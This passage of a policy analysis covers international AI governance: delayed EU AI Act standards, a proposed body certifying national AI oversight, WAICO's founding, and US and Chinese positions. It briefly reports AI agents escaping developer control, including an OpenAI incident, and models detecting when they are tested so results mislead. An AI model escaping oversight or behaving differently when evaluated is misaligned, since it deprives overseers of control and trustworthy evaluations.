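| December 2027 | New start date for rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, originally August 2026 |
| August 2028 | New start date for rules on high-risk AI inside regulated products, originally August 2027 |

The second deadline was August 2025 according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), but August 2026 according to a presentation from the Council of the EU. Most of the standards were unfinished on both dates. By October 2026 only EN 18286 was ready, and ICTRecht expects the next group between 2026 and 2027 (*AI standards crucial for AI Act compliance*).

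CEN and CENELEC had warned of the delay in April 2025, when they told Euronews that they would probably finish in 2026 (Kroet, 2025). Adam Leon Smith, who chairs an industry consortium on AI quality, blamed the complexity of the task, a tight timetable and the need for agreement within one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. Some of the law's requirements also had no equivalent in existing international work. In a later post, Smith described how the hundreds of experts involved argued over working methods and who could take part.

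To catch up, CEN and CENELEC had a small group of experts finish the six most delayed drafts. They also allowed a standard to skip its final vote if the public enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls these measures exceptional and temporary. If a standard skips the vote, the committee addresses comments from the enquiry only in the next version, so companies may spend money complying with a text that the committee already plans to correct.

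EN 18286 covers quality management for providers of high-risk AI, including how they document and control a system over its life. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as "a clearer route" for companies to show that they comply with the EU's law. ISO/IEC 42001 could not serve this purpose because, according to the British standards body BSI (2026), no existing standard matched the duties listed in that law. A company that sells AI in Europe and elsewhere may therefore need to follow both standards.

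The Commission waited almost 41 months from its request to the first standard with legal effect. At the pace the Scientific Panel reported, the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete would have doubled about six to ten times in that time.

The delay also set back the law itself. In the amending regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), lawmakers said that late standards and slow preparation by national authorities had burdened companies more than expected. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the rules for high-risk uses would have applied.

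None of these standards is for frontier models. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked for standards on general-purpose AI. It relies instead on a code of practice that independent experts drafted in less than a year. A company that follows the code gets no presumption of compliance, but the EU had a usable text while its standards committee was still working. For fast-moving technology, a short code that experts can revise may be the better first step.

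### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues proposed a way to give standards more force across borders. Countries would set up an International AI Organization to certify governments' oversight of civilian AI, without certifying companies or their models. The scheme would work in four steps:

1. The organisation develops minimum standards with national regulators and industry. These could require licences for training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, for the companies behind them, and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
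2. Each country writes the standards into its own law and supervises its companies. A country without the staff can ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf.
3. The organisation assesses whether the country's laws meet the standards and whether its regulator can enforce them.
4. Certified countries refuse imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries. They can also stop selling them advanced chips.

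A country could be required to apply these trade limits to keep its own certificate. Governments often avoid punishing a partner because each would rather leave the burden to someone else, but here a government that went easy on an uncertified partner would risk losing its own access to other markets. However, Trager and colleagues admit that if one large market left, it could set off a cascade of other departures.

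The design also protects commercial secrets better than IAEA-style inspection would, because American and Chinese officials would each examine their own country's companies. That makes the scheme easier to accept but weaker as a check on the two countries that matter most. If the American regulator reported that American companies were following the rules, the organisation would have few independent ways to verify it. The organisation might also have to accept some technical standards without explanation, because explaining them could reveal how the best models work.

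Trade limits are harder to apply to software than to goods. A customs officer can stop a shipment of chips but not a model that someone downloads. The ban would also reach products whose supply chains include uncertified AI. It might cover a car, for example, if engineers in an uncertified country used AI to write the code for its brakes. AI now writes so much software that a strict ban could cover a large share of world trade, while a loose one would be easy to evade.

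### Lessons from aviation and money laundering

Trager and colleagues based their proposal partly on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering.

| | ICAO | FATF | Proposed AI organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | A 1944 treaty | A decision by the G7, without a treaty | Could start without a treaty |
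| What it assesses | Governments' oversight of aviation | Laws against money laundering and how well authorities apply them | Governments' oversight of AI |
| Cost of failing | Other countries can turn away the country's airlines | A place on a public list, which makes foreign banks wary | Lost trade in AI products and chips |

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits governments and publishes the results, but it cannot ground planes, and countries decide how to respond to its findings. The US Federal Aviation Administration makes its own assessments and can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if that country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards. China recognises foreign crew licences only if they meet those standards. A government that wants its airlines to fly to the largest markets therefore has a strong reason to comply.

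Countries that fall short can also get help. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan found a serious safety problem, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States joined ICAO staff to train local officials, and the country fixed the problem. This is good evidence that audits and practical help can improve compliance, though it is only one case.

The accident figures are harder to interpret. Trager and colleagues report that the number of civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Jet engines, radar and better pilot training would have made flying safer anyway. Airlines also have their own reasons to avoid crashes, which are highly visible and drive customers away. An AI developer that takes too many risks, by contrast, may show no sign of it for years.

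The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a closer model for a body without a treaty. Its members evaluate one another against 40 recommendations, and countries with serious weaknesses go on a "grey" or "black" list. The share of countries in compliance rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. But a country can pass the right laws and seldom use them. FATF also rates results against 11 outcomes, but Trager and colleagues concede that its effect is difficult to measure because nobody knows how much money criminals launder. An AI certifier would face the same problem with a country that created a regulator but gave it too few staff to enforce the rules.

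Both bodies also had support from the most powerful countries. A small country has to respond when its banks lose foreign partners. But if the United States refused certification, its partners would have to choose between enforcing the rules and using many of the world's best AI models, and most would probably choose the models.

### The network of government institutes

Government institutes that test AI have begun to agree on methods without a certification body. They formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with the United Kingdom as coordinator, according to the British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

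Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They do not issue binding rules. At a meeting in Seoul in 2026, they presented their first guide for outside evaluators. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), summarises the guide, which covers how to choose a test, how to draw out everything a model can do, what records to keep and how to make results comparable.

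When members tested models together, they found that their results were hard to compare. In a first trial in 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers all tested Llama 3.1, an open model from the American company Meta, and learned that small differences in method could change the scores. A later exercise covered AI agents in several languages. Until institutes run tests the same way, a regulator in Nairobi cannot tell whether a model that passed a test in London would also pass one in Kenya.

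The United States voted against the UN's Scientific Panel but has a leading role in this network. Its institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, hosted the December 2025 meeting in San Diego. The institute is part of NIST, the American standards agency, which wrote that the early consensus there reflected many of the institute's efforts and that the institute would keep advocating "for U.S. interests" (NIST, 2026). The Seoul guide also builds on a NIST document. Washington gives up little through this kind of cooperation, because it can shape the methods and has no duty to act on the results.

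China, unlike the United States, is not a member of the network whose members test frontier models, so it has little reason to accept the network's methods as the basis for an agreement to pace AI. The two countries do share a forum for general standards on how to manage AI, since both they and Russia belong to the joint technical committee above SC 42.

### Company influence, rivalry and unsettled science

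Companies know most about how AI systems work, and they can pay staff to spend months on a draft, which charities and universities rarely can. Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying, questioned the Commission about the mix of experts on the committee working on the EU's AI standards, and later complained to the European Ombudsman about the transparency and inclusiveness of that work. CEN and CENELEC reply that the committee has the widest participation in the history of European AI standards, including small companies and civil society groups, but being invited to take part does not pay for staff time. Two of the twelve people who wrote the certification proposal worked at Microsoft, which has a strong interest in how such a scheme would treat it.

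Poorer countries have even less influence. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), the committee above SC 42, listed 25 participating countries for its meeting in São Paulo in May. Only two, Nigeria and South Africa, were African, and Brazil was the only one from Latin America. The network of institutes has one African member and none from Latin America. Governments that don't take part in the drafting can still vote on an ISO draft, but by then the experts have chosen which problems the standard covers. WTO rules may later encourage those governments to base their laws on the standard.

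National delegations also defend commercial and political interests. A company whose methods become the standard saves the cost of changing them, while its competitors have to adapt. In 2019 Chinese companies proposed facial recognition standards at ITU, and human rights groups worried that developing countries would copy them into national policy. ISO's voting rules prevent one country from imposing or blocking a standard, but encourage vague texts that enough delegations can accept.

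Standard-setting bodies also lack scientific knowledge that more money and fairer committees would not supply. Engineers can specify how strong an aircraft's wing must be because they understand why wings break, but no one has a comparable theory of why an AI model would escape its developer's control. Members of the network still list among their open questions how to test a whole AI system, as opposed to the model inside it. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, so a developer could follow a standard exactly and still get a misleading result.

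For now, standards bodies can do more good by specifying how to run and report tests than by specifying which score makes a model safe. A common format for test records and incident reports would let regulators compare results from different countries, and would remain useful if researchers changed their minds about the dangers. A pass mark set too early could do harm, because companies would train their models to reach it and governments might treat a passing score as proof of safety.

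## Would one global body work better than several overlapping ones?

Governments can now take a problem with AI to the UN, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, the OECD, the G7 or the next AI summit. These forums share many topics and some members, but none can give orders to another or compel an AI company to do anything. A single body might waste less effort and have more influence if the most powerful countries were willing to join it.

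### Who does what

| Body | Members | Powers | Main output so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel (UN) | 40 experts | Assesses evidence | A preliminary report and a brief on AI agents |
| Global Dialogue (UN) | Open to all 193 UN members | Discussion only | A summary by the co-chairs and a directory of UN projects |
| WAICO | 38 founding countries by November 2026 | Can coordinate policies and standards once three countries ratify | Its founding agreement |
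| OECD, with the Global Partnership on AI | 44 countries when the two combined in 2024 | Non-binding recommendations | AI principles, a widely copied definition of AI and an incident monitor |
| G7 | Seven large democracies, with the EU | Joint statements | A voluntary code for AI developers and a declaration on children's safety online |
| AI summits | Different at each summit | Declarations and company pledges | The Bletchley declaration and the International AI Safety Report |

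The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based group of 38 mostly rich countries, has probably had the most influence on the wording of AI rules. It adopted a set of AI principles in May 2019, and a month later the G20, which includes China, adopted principles drawn from them. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention define an AI system much as the OECD does. In July 2024 the OECD combined its AI work with the Global Partnership on AI, the successor to the panel that Canada and France had planned.

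The OECD also counts AI incidents. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) uses its data to show a rise from about 400 incidents in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. The OECD finds incidents by searching the news, so some of the rise may come from journalists paying more attention to AI. This method also misses incidents that companies keep secret.

In 2023, the G7 began its Hiroshima AI Process and produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD collects companies' reports on how they follow it. Ministers updated the reporting framework in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues note that the G7 leaders left the process out of their texts when they met in Évian, France, in June. The leaders had lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies. They also discussed supply chains and sharing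 information about incidents, and brought in India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt as partner countries.

The AI summits have no permanent secretariat, so each host can change the agenda. Britain's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 was about safety, and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed its declaration along with the EU. In Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. France widened the agenda to investment and public benefit in February 2025, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration. India called its February 2026 summit in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit and gave more attention to development. Hosts can respond quickly to new concerns, but nobody is responsible for checking whether earlier promises were kept.

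### How China founded WAICO

China proposed a global AI cooperation organisation on 26 July 2025, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Premier Li Qiang presented the idea at that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai. President Xi Jinping promoted it later that year at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies, where the United States skipped the leaders' meeting.

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, with Guterres present. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. The African signatories included South Africa and Kenya, and the Asian ones included Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan. *World Artificial Intelligence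 Cooperation Organization Established* (RCC, 2026), from a communications group of former Soviet states, names six of the group's members as founders: Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan.

Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By 9 November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. That is about a fifth of the UN's membership.

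No Western country signed up to WAICO in July, according to The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*. The United States, Britain and the members of the European Union all stayed out, so the organization includes only one of the two leading AI powers.

### What the members agreed to

The agreement gives WAICO four purposes: to make AI available to everyone, to expand cooperation on fair terms, to narrow the gap in access between countries, and to deal with AI's risks together (Magliveras, 2026). Like the two UN bodies, WAICO covers only civilian AI.

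WAICO's specific functions are to match members that need AI services with members that can supply them, and to help countries build skills and capacity. It is also meant to coordinate members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and to encourage joint work on open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. It is to cooperate with other organisations and promote "convergence with the process within the U.N. framework". None of these functions involves inspecting data centres, testing frontier models before release or punishing a member.

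All members sit on a Council, which meets in full session each year and elects a chairperson. The agreement also creates a secretariat. The Council can take a decision only if two-thirds of its members are present, and it must try to reach consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. The table shows how many votes a decision would need if only the minimum number of members attended and all of them voted.

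| Members | Minimum attendance | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

With 38 members, 18 countries could decide a question against the votes of eight others if the remaining 12 were absent. Magliveras says 13 votes would be enough with 29 members, but two-thirds of 20 is 13.3, so it would take 14. According to him, no country has a veto, including China. China's influence is more likely to come from hosting the headquarters and from having models, chips and training that other members want.

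The day after the signing, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. If the other 37 founders shared them equally, each would get about 27 a year. That many places would be useful to a small ministry but modest for a country the size of Indonesia.

Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, a UN agency that sorts countries into ten payment classes, plus one for the least developed. The Council can also take a country's level of development into account. WAICO may earn money from joint projects and accept donations from companies, individuals and other governments, provided the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. A Chinese AI company could therefore help fund WAICO, as an American one could help fund the UN's Scientific Panel.

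The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China became the first country to ratify when its legislature voted to do so on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The low threshold lets WAICO start work quickly, but Magliveras warns that an organisation with three members would in practice be little more than a bilateral arrangement, since two of them could take decisions. Any state may join with the Council's approval, and a member can leave with a year's notice.

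### Partner or rival to the UN?

China presents WAICO as a response to developing countries' requests for a larger role in AI. Xi called it "an important milestone in the history of AI development", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). In a November commentary, *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), the state newspaper Economic Daily (经济日报) complained that AI governance was badly fragmented and that developing countries were severely under-represented. Founding another organisation seems unlikely to reduce fragmentation, though it addresses the complaint about representation more directly.

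Chinese officials also stress WAICO's link to the UN. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Guterres welcomed it as a "natural development" of an AI governance initiative that Xi had proposed in 2023, and said that every nation needed a seat at the table. His presence gave the ceremony some of the UN's prestige, but WAICO is not a UN agency.

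Critics see WAICO as a rival system. The Decoder called it China's clearest attempt yet to build a parallel structure for governing AI outside Western influence. Magliveras points out that one state devised the project and has carried it out so far, and he mentions a suggestion that China will use WAICO's work to influence UN discussions. An Asian diplomat, quoted by TNW from a Reuters report, said that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries" that are being left behind.

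The agreement supports part of each account. Any state can join, without the commitment to democratic institutions that the Canadian and French panel would have required. That makes WAICO more inclusive on paper than several Western-led forums. But promoting convergence with the UN is a much looser commitment than following UN decisions, and WAICO has its own council, budget and staff. Its members could also agree on a technical standard in Shanghai and support it together at ISO or the ITU. This would be ordinary diplomacy, since other groups of countries coordinate their votes in the same way, but it would give China more influence over standards than it has alone.

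Magliveras raises the possibility that WAICO could adopt legally binding principles without a new treaty, which neither UN body can do. The functions he lists are mostly coordination and promotion, so they give this idea little support. WAICO's first decisions will be better evidence of what kind of body it is than either side's description.

### The case for a central body

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares one central organisation with a scattered set of institutions, using the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements. The paper gives two fairly strong arguments for centralising, two against, and others that depend on how governments design the organisation.

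One argument for a single body is that it could have more authority. The WTO became the main place to settle trade disputes, and negotiators of environmental treaties have sometimes avoided trade restrictions for fear of conflict with its rules. A central AI body with similar authority could influence governments well beyond its own meetings, but it could discourage good rules elsewhere as easily as bad ones.

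A single body would also be more efficient. Governments would pay for only one secretariat, and a small foreign ministry could follow one set of negotiations more easily than six. Scattered forums favour countries with large diplomatic services, even when every meeting is formally open to all.

Central bodies are often slow, however. The first round of negotiations under the postwar trade agreement, in 1947, took less than a year and involved about two dozen countries. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, took more than seven years and involved over 120. The later talks also covered many more subjects, so the number of countries explains only part of the delay. Large organisations are also hard to reform. The Security Council still gives vetoes to the five powers that received them in 1945, and a body founded around the AI leaders of 2026 could be just as hard to change.

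Strict rules also make wide membership harder to achieve. Negotiators of the Council of Europe's AI convention weakened its duties on private companies partly to keep the United States interested. A central body that needs every country to join would face this pressure on every rule, whereas a smaller group can write stricter rules for itself and hope that others join later.

Having several forums lets countries choose the one most likely to give them what they want, a practice known as forum shopping. In the 1980s rich countries moved negotiations on patents and copyright into trade talks, where they could offer access to their markets in exchange for stricter protection. Forum shopping can also rescue a blocked proposal. When UN talks failed to produce a ban on landmines in the 1990s, Canada and its partners negotiated one outside the UN, and most countries have joined it, though the United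 States, China and Russia have not.

Separate bodies can also undo each other's work. After governments agreed to phase out CFCs, manufacturers replaced many of them with HFCs, which do not damage the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. The members of the ozone treaty did not agree to reduce HFCs until 2016. A similar conflict could arise over AI, because WAICO is supposed to help spread open-source models, while a treaty limiting frontier AI would have to stop people from copying the most dangerous ones. A single organisation would at least have to confront the conflict, though its members might still fail to resolve it.

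Cihon and his co-authors concluded that a well-designed central body could be better than a fragmented system, but that a badly designed one might be worse because governments could be stuck with it. They expected fragmentation to continue for the time being, and wanted researchers to watch whether the scattered institutions were organising themselves into a working system or were inadequate.

### The case for a network

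In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Klein and Patrick (2024) thought a single comprehensive institution unlikely. They expected a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge, because AI raises many different problems and governments have different interests in each. For instance, an organisation that assesses evidence needs independent scientists, while one that limits military uses needs the countries with the most advanced armed forces to take part.

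*Moving beyond competition* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2026) likewise proposes building international cooperation on AI domain by domain. Under this approach, a dispute over one subject need not stop progress on another. The United States and China might cooperate on reporting incidents while still competing over chips, and African countries could pool money for computing power without waiting for either country.

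A network is also more likely to survive the loss of a major member. If the United States left a central organisation, all of its programmes could suffer, while a country that leaves one forum in a network may stay in the others. The United States opposes the UN's Scientific Panel but still helps develop testing methods in the network of government institutes.

How well overlapping bodies work depends on whether their tasks affect one another. Two organisations that both train officials may waste some money, but the officials still learn, and a country can turn to one if the other attaches unwelcome conditions. Two incompatible systems for reporting AI incidents are more harmful, because they make patterns across countries harder to spot. A limit on training frontier models is the hardest case, since it fails if any country with enough chips stays outside. Even that requires one agreement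 among those countries, not one organisation for every AI problem.

### Testing the arguments on the summer of 2026

In about five weeks, from mid-June to mid-July, governments held the G7 summit and the first Global Dialogue, and signed the WAICO agreement. The United States also hosted a summit of Pax Silica, a group it had launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. On 2 July the ITU's secretary-general, the president of Rwanda and the head of the software company Salesforce launched another body, the AI for Good Global Commission. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state, UN officials and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Anthropic.

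The meeting schedule supports the argument that a single body would be more efficient. The Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July overlapped with the ITU's AI for Good summit and with a week-long forum on the information society. Holding all three in Geneva saved on travel, but a delegation of one or two people could not attend everything. Delegates who wanted to follow WAICO had to be in Shanghai nine days later.

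Several groups also worked on the same technical problem, how to test AI. The ITU held a workshop on testing and benchmarking AI on 8 July, and a Chinese government research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, launched an international initiative to pool testing resources. The network of government institutes was already writing its own guide for evaluators. Competing methods can be useful while the science is young, but they also make it easier for a company to choose the test that suits it.

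The smaller groups moved faster than the UN, which held the first meeting of its dialogue almost 22 months after promising it in the Global Digital Compact. China took less than a year to turn WAICO from a proposal into a signed agreement, and Pax Silica grew to 24 signatories in about six months. Both had a powerful sponsor that could set the terms and invite others to accept them. Neither has yet shown that it can produce results as quickly as it recruits members. Pax Silica has at least planned grants of $1 million to $50 million for a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a trial in Panama.

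Governments were also taking part in several forums at once. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in late June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Brazil and Kenya were partner countries at the G7 summit before they signed in Shanghai, and Togo has a seat on the AI for Good Global Commission and is also a WAICO founder. Many countries see no need to pick a side, so "parallel order" is too simple a description. A smaller country can seek chips from American suppliers and models or training from China, and having both options strengthens its bargaining position. This also makes common rules harder to enforce, because a country that dislikes a condition in one forum can look for help in another.

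The escape of OpenAI's agents, which the company disclosed in July, was the hardest test of these forums' authority. G7 leaders had discussed incident sharing a month earlier, but none of the forums had the power to demand the company's records. The Global Dialogue could discuss safety in general, and WAICO had not started work. A single central body with the Dialogue's powers could not have demanded the records either. A small group of countries that required incident reports from their own companies would have been more useful, especially if it included the United States.

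The forums showed some signs of the self-organisation that Cihon and his co-authors had hoped for. Policy experts who met later in July saw them converging on a similar list of risks, including job losses, biological weapons and threats to personal autonomy. Tanner and colleagues report that the experts partly credited the International AI Safety Report and the Scientific Panel's preliminary report. Separate bodies can use the same evidence without a common authority, although agreeing on a list of risks is much easier than agreeing on who should reduce them.

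The experience of that summer suggests that a few shared services would work better than a single organisation for everything. A common format for incident reports would be a good start, because the OECD, the UN and WAICO could all use it without merging or giving up members. Shared testing methods could follow as the science improves. The second Global Dialogue, in May 2027, will be an early test of how seriously WAICO's members take convergence with the UN. They could bring their proposed standards to New York for everyone to discuss, or adopt them in Shanghai first and then ask other countries to follow.

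## Why do the major powers disagree about a global AI body?

The United States rejects global governance of AI, while China wants the UN at the centre of it. Most other governments favour some form of international cooperation but disagree about how much to leave to independent experts. Despite their disagreement, the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks about AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents to each other.

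### The American position

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, explained the American position to the Security Council on 24 September 2025. He rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. He also called existential risk an "ideological fixation", and a government that doubts the danger has little reason to accept rules meant to prevent it.

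The administration had given other reasons in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which argued that many international efforts favoured "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that China's Communist Party had growing influence over them. The plan aimed to counter that influence. The United States could have done so by leading international bodies, but CSIS concluded from Kratsios's remarks that he wanted to minimise their role. However, American absence from these bodies leaves China more room to influence them.

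The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), prepared for a General Assembly committee that October, called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive". The United States wanted AI governance to respect national sovereignty, and it voted against the Scientific Panel's members on the same ground four months later.

Kratsios offered an alternative in New Delhi in February 2026. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he defined AI sovereignty as owning and using the best technology for the benefit of one's own people. He advised countries to aim for strategic autonomy and quick adoption rather than try to build everything themselves. They could buy parts of the "American AI stack", meaning American chips, models and software, and keep sensitive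 data within their borders.

Several government programmes support this offer:

- The Commerce Department will include partner countries' leading AI companies in the packages it promotes for export.
- A new branch of the Peace Corps will send volunteers to help countries use AI in public services.
- The Treasury is launching a World Bank fund for countries that have difficulty adopting AI, and other American agencies are offering loans and finance.
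- NIST will help develop standards for secure AI agents that work with one another.

A health ministry that wants AI in its clinics next year might get more from the World Bank fund than from the Global Dialogue, which has no money. But the ministry would still depend on decisions in Washington, such as the export controls that interrupted access to two Anthropic models in the summer of 2026. The fund also complicates the American case against international bodies. The United States has the largest share of votes at the bank, so it may object mainly to organisations it cannot steer.

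President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI in his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026. Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026) reported that other leaders, alarmed by incidents in which AI had escaped human control, asked for stronger safeguards, while Trump promoted "super intelligence", his preferred name for the technology. Two days later he said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026) quotes him as adding, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice).

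American prosecutors can punish a company in the United States that breaks the law, but they usually act after the harm and have little power over a developer in Shanghai or Hangzhou. Trump's argument is a reasonable defence of existing law for domestic dangers, but it doesn't address foreign ones.

The United States has not always taken this position. It endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019, during Trump's first term. Under President Biden, it led a General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024 and signed the Council of Europe's AI convention. It was the leading AI power throughout, so its lead alone cannot explain its present hostility. A later administration could change course.

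### What China wants

Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese vice foreign minister, spoke in the same Security Council debate as Kratsios. He opposed "unilateralism and protectionism" and wanted countries to develop norms and standards by consensus. He also condemned "high fences around a small yard", meaning American controls on advanced technology. China's speakers at the UN that week warned against leaving AI governance to an exclusive group of wealthy nations.

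These views match China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, three days after the American plan. The Chinese plan presents the UN as the main forum for AI governance and links new rules to narrowing the digital divide. A year later, Xi Jinping called for shared governance rules and technical standards at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, around the time China founded WAICO.

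China has practical reasons for its position. Standards that everyone negotiates would reduce the influence of American companies, whose products often set the standard because so many people use them. Criticism of technological barriers appeals to poorer countries that want access to AI. Removing the barriers would also benefit China directly, since it is the main target of American chip controls.

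China's support for global governance has required few concessions so far, since neither the UN's two AI bodies nor WAICO can restrict Chinese developers. China's response to a proposal for foreign inspectors on its territory would be much better evidence of how far its support goes.

Chinese officials have also become more willing to discuss the most serious risks. In September 2026 the Chinese leadership and state-backed media dismissed Dario Amodei's warnings about frontier AI as "fearmongering", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). But in November Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned in *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival.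 Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

Officials read the party journal Qiushi to learn what the leadership considers acceptable. This essay is not a negotiating position, but it makes such warnings harder to dismiss as an American trick. Xi used similar language when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, saying the two countries should coordinate to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

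### Europe, Russia, India and the developing countries

The European Union supports both UN bodies and wants them to base their work on independent science. It also has a commercial interest in wider rules, because European companies already have to follow the AI Act and would compete on more equal terms if other countries adopted similar laws.

Russia voted for the Scientific Panel's members and helped found WAICO, but it guards national sovereignty closely, as it showed in the 2024 dispute over the Pact for the Future. It appears to accept international bodies as long as governments control them.

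India has mostly treated AI as a means of development, which was the emphasis of the New Delhi summit. It has also cooperated with Western-led groups, and in 2019 it showed interest in the panel that Canada and France planned. It therefore has less need than China to build an alternative to those groups.

The Group of 77 and China wants the Global Dialogue to reduce gaps in computing infrastructure, technical capacity and skills, as Iraq said on the group's behalf at the Dialogue's launch in September 2025. China and the rest of the group share this goal but have different needs. China already builds frontier AI and wants freedom from American controls, whereas most of the others need a supplier and could choose an American one.

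Supporters of the UN process also disagree with each other about how much governments should shape the Scientific Panel, and a change in the US position would not settle that dispute. CSIS points out that a larger role for governments could give non-democratic governments influence over the panel.

### Fear that the rival gains more

A government may reject an agreement that would help both it and a rival if it expects the rival to gain more. Suppose a government values an agreement at its own gain minus *k* times its rival's gain. If *k* is 0, it considers only its own gain. If *k* is 1, a gain for the rival cancels out an equal gain of its own. The gains in this table are invented.

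| Agreement | American gain | Chinese gain | Value to the US if *k* = 0 | If *k* = 0.5 | If *k* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Limit on frontier training | 6 | 10 | 6 | 1 | −3 |

When *k* is 0.9, the United States accepts the channel and refuses the limit, even though it would gain three times as much from the limit. It would refuse the limit at any *k* above 0.6. With the same figures, China would value the limit at 10 − 0.9 × 6, or 4.6, and accept it. But Chinese officials may expect the United States to gain more, because a limit could freeze the American lead. If each government expects the other to gain more, both refuse the limit.

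In September, Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the race, while the Chinese side thought Amodei's warnings were meant to help the United States. Asia Times (2026) had reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after so many countries had joined China's new organisation in Shanghai.

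Yet within days of trading these accusations, the two governments agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel. Fear of the rival is a good explanation for the lack of limits on AI, but the agreement shows that it does not prevent cooperation that benefits both sides about equally. A shared estimate of what each would give up could also help, although neither has an obvious reason to believe the other's figures.

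### Chips and computing power

The United States and China would give up different things under a limit because their computing power is so unequal. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), the research group Epoch AI compared Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest data centers, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Horinger has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. If both used their chips equally well, a training run that took a week at Colossus 2 would take about 14 weeks at Horinger.

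Epoch AI found that China has plenty of energy, so energy is not its main problem. Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. The comparison covers single sites, and the national gap may be smaller. According to the Scientific Panel, the United States had five times China's share of the computing power in the largest known clusters in 2025.

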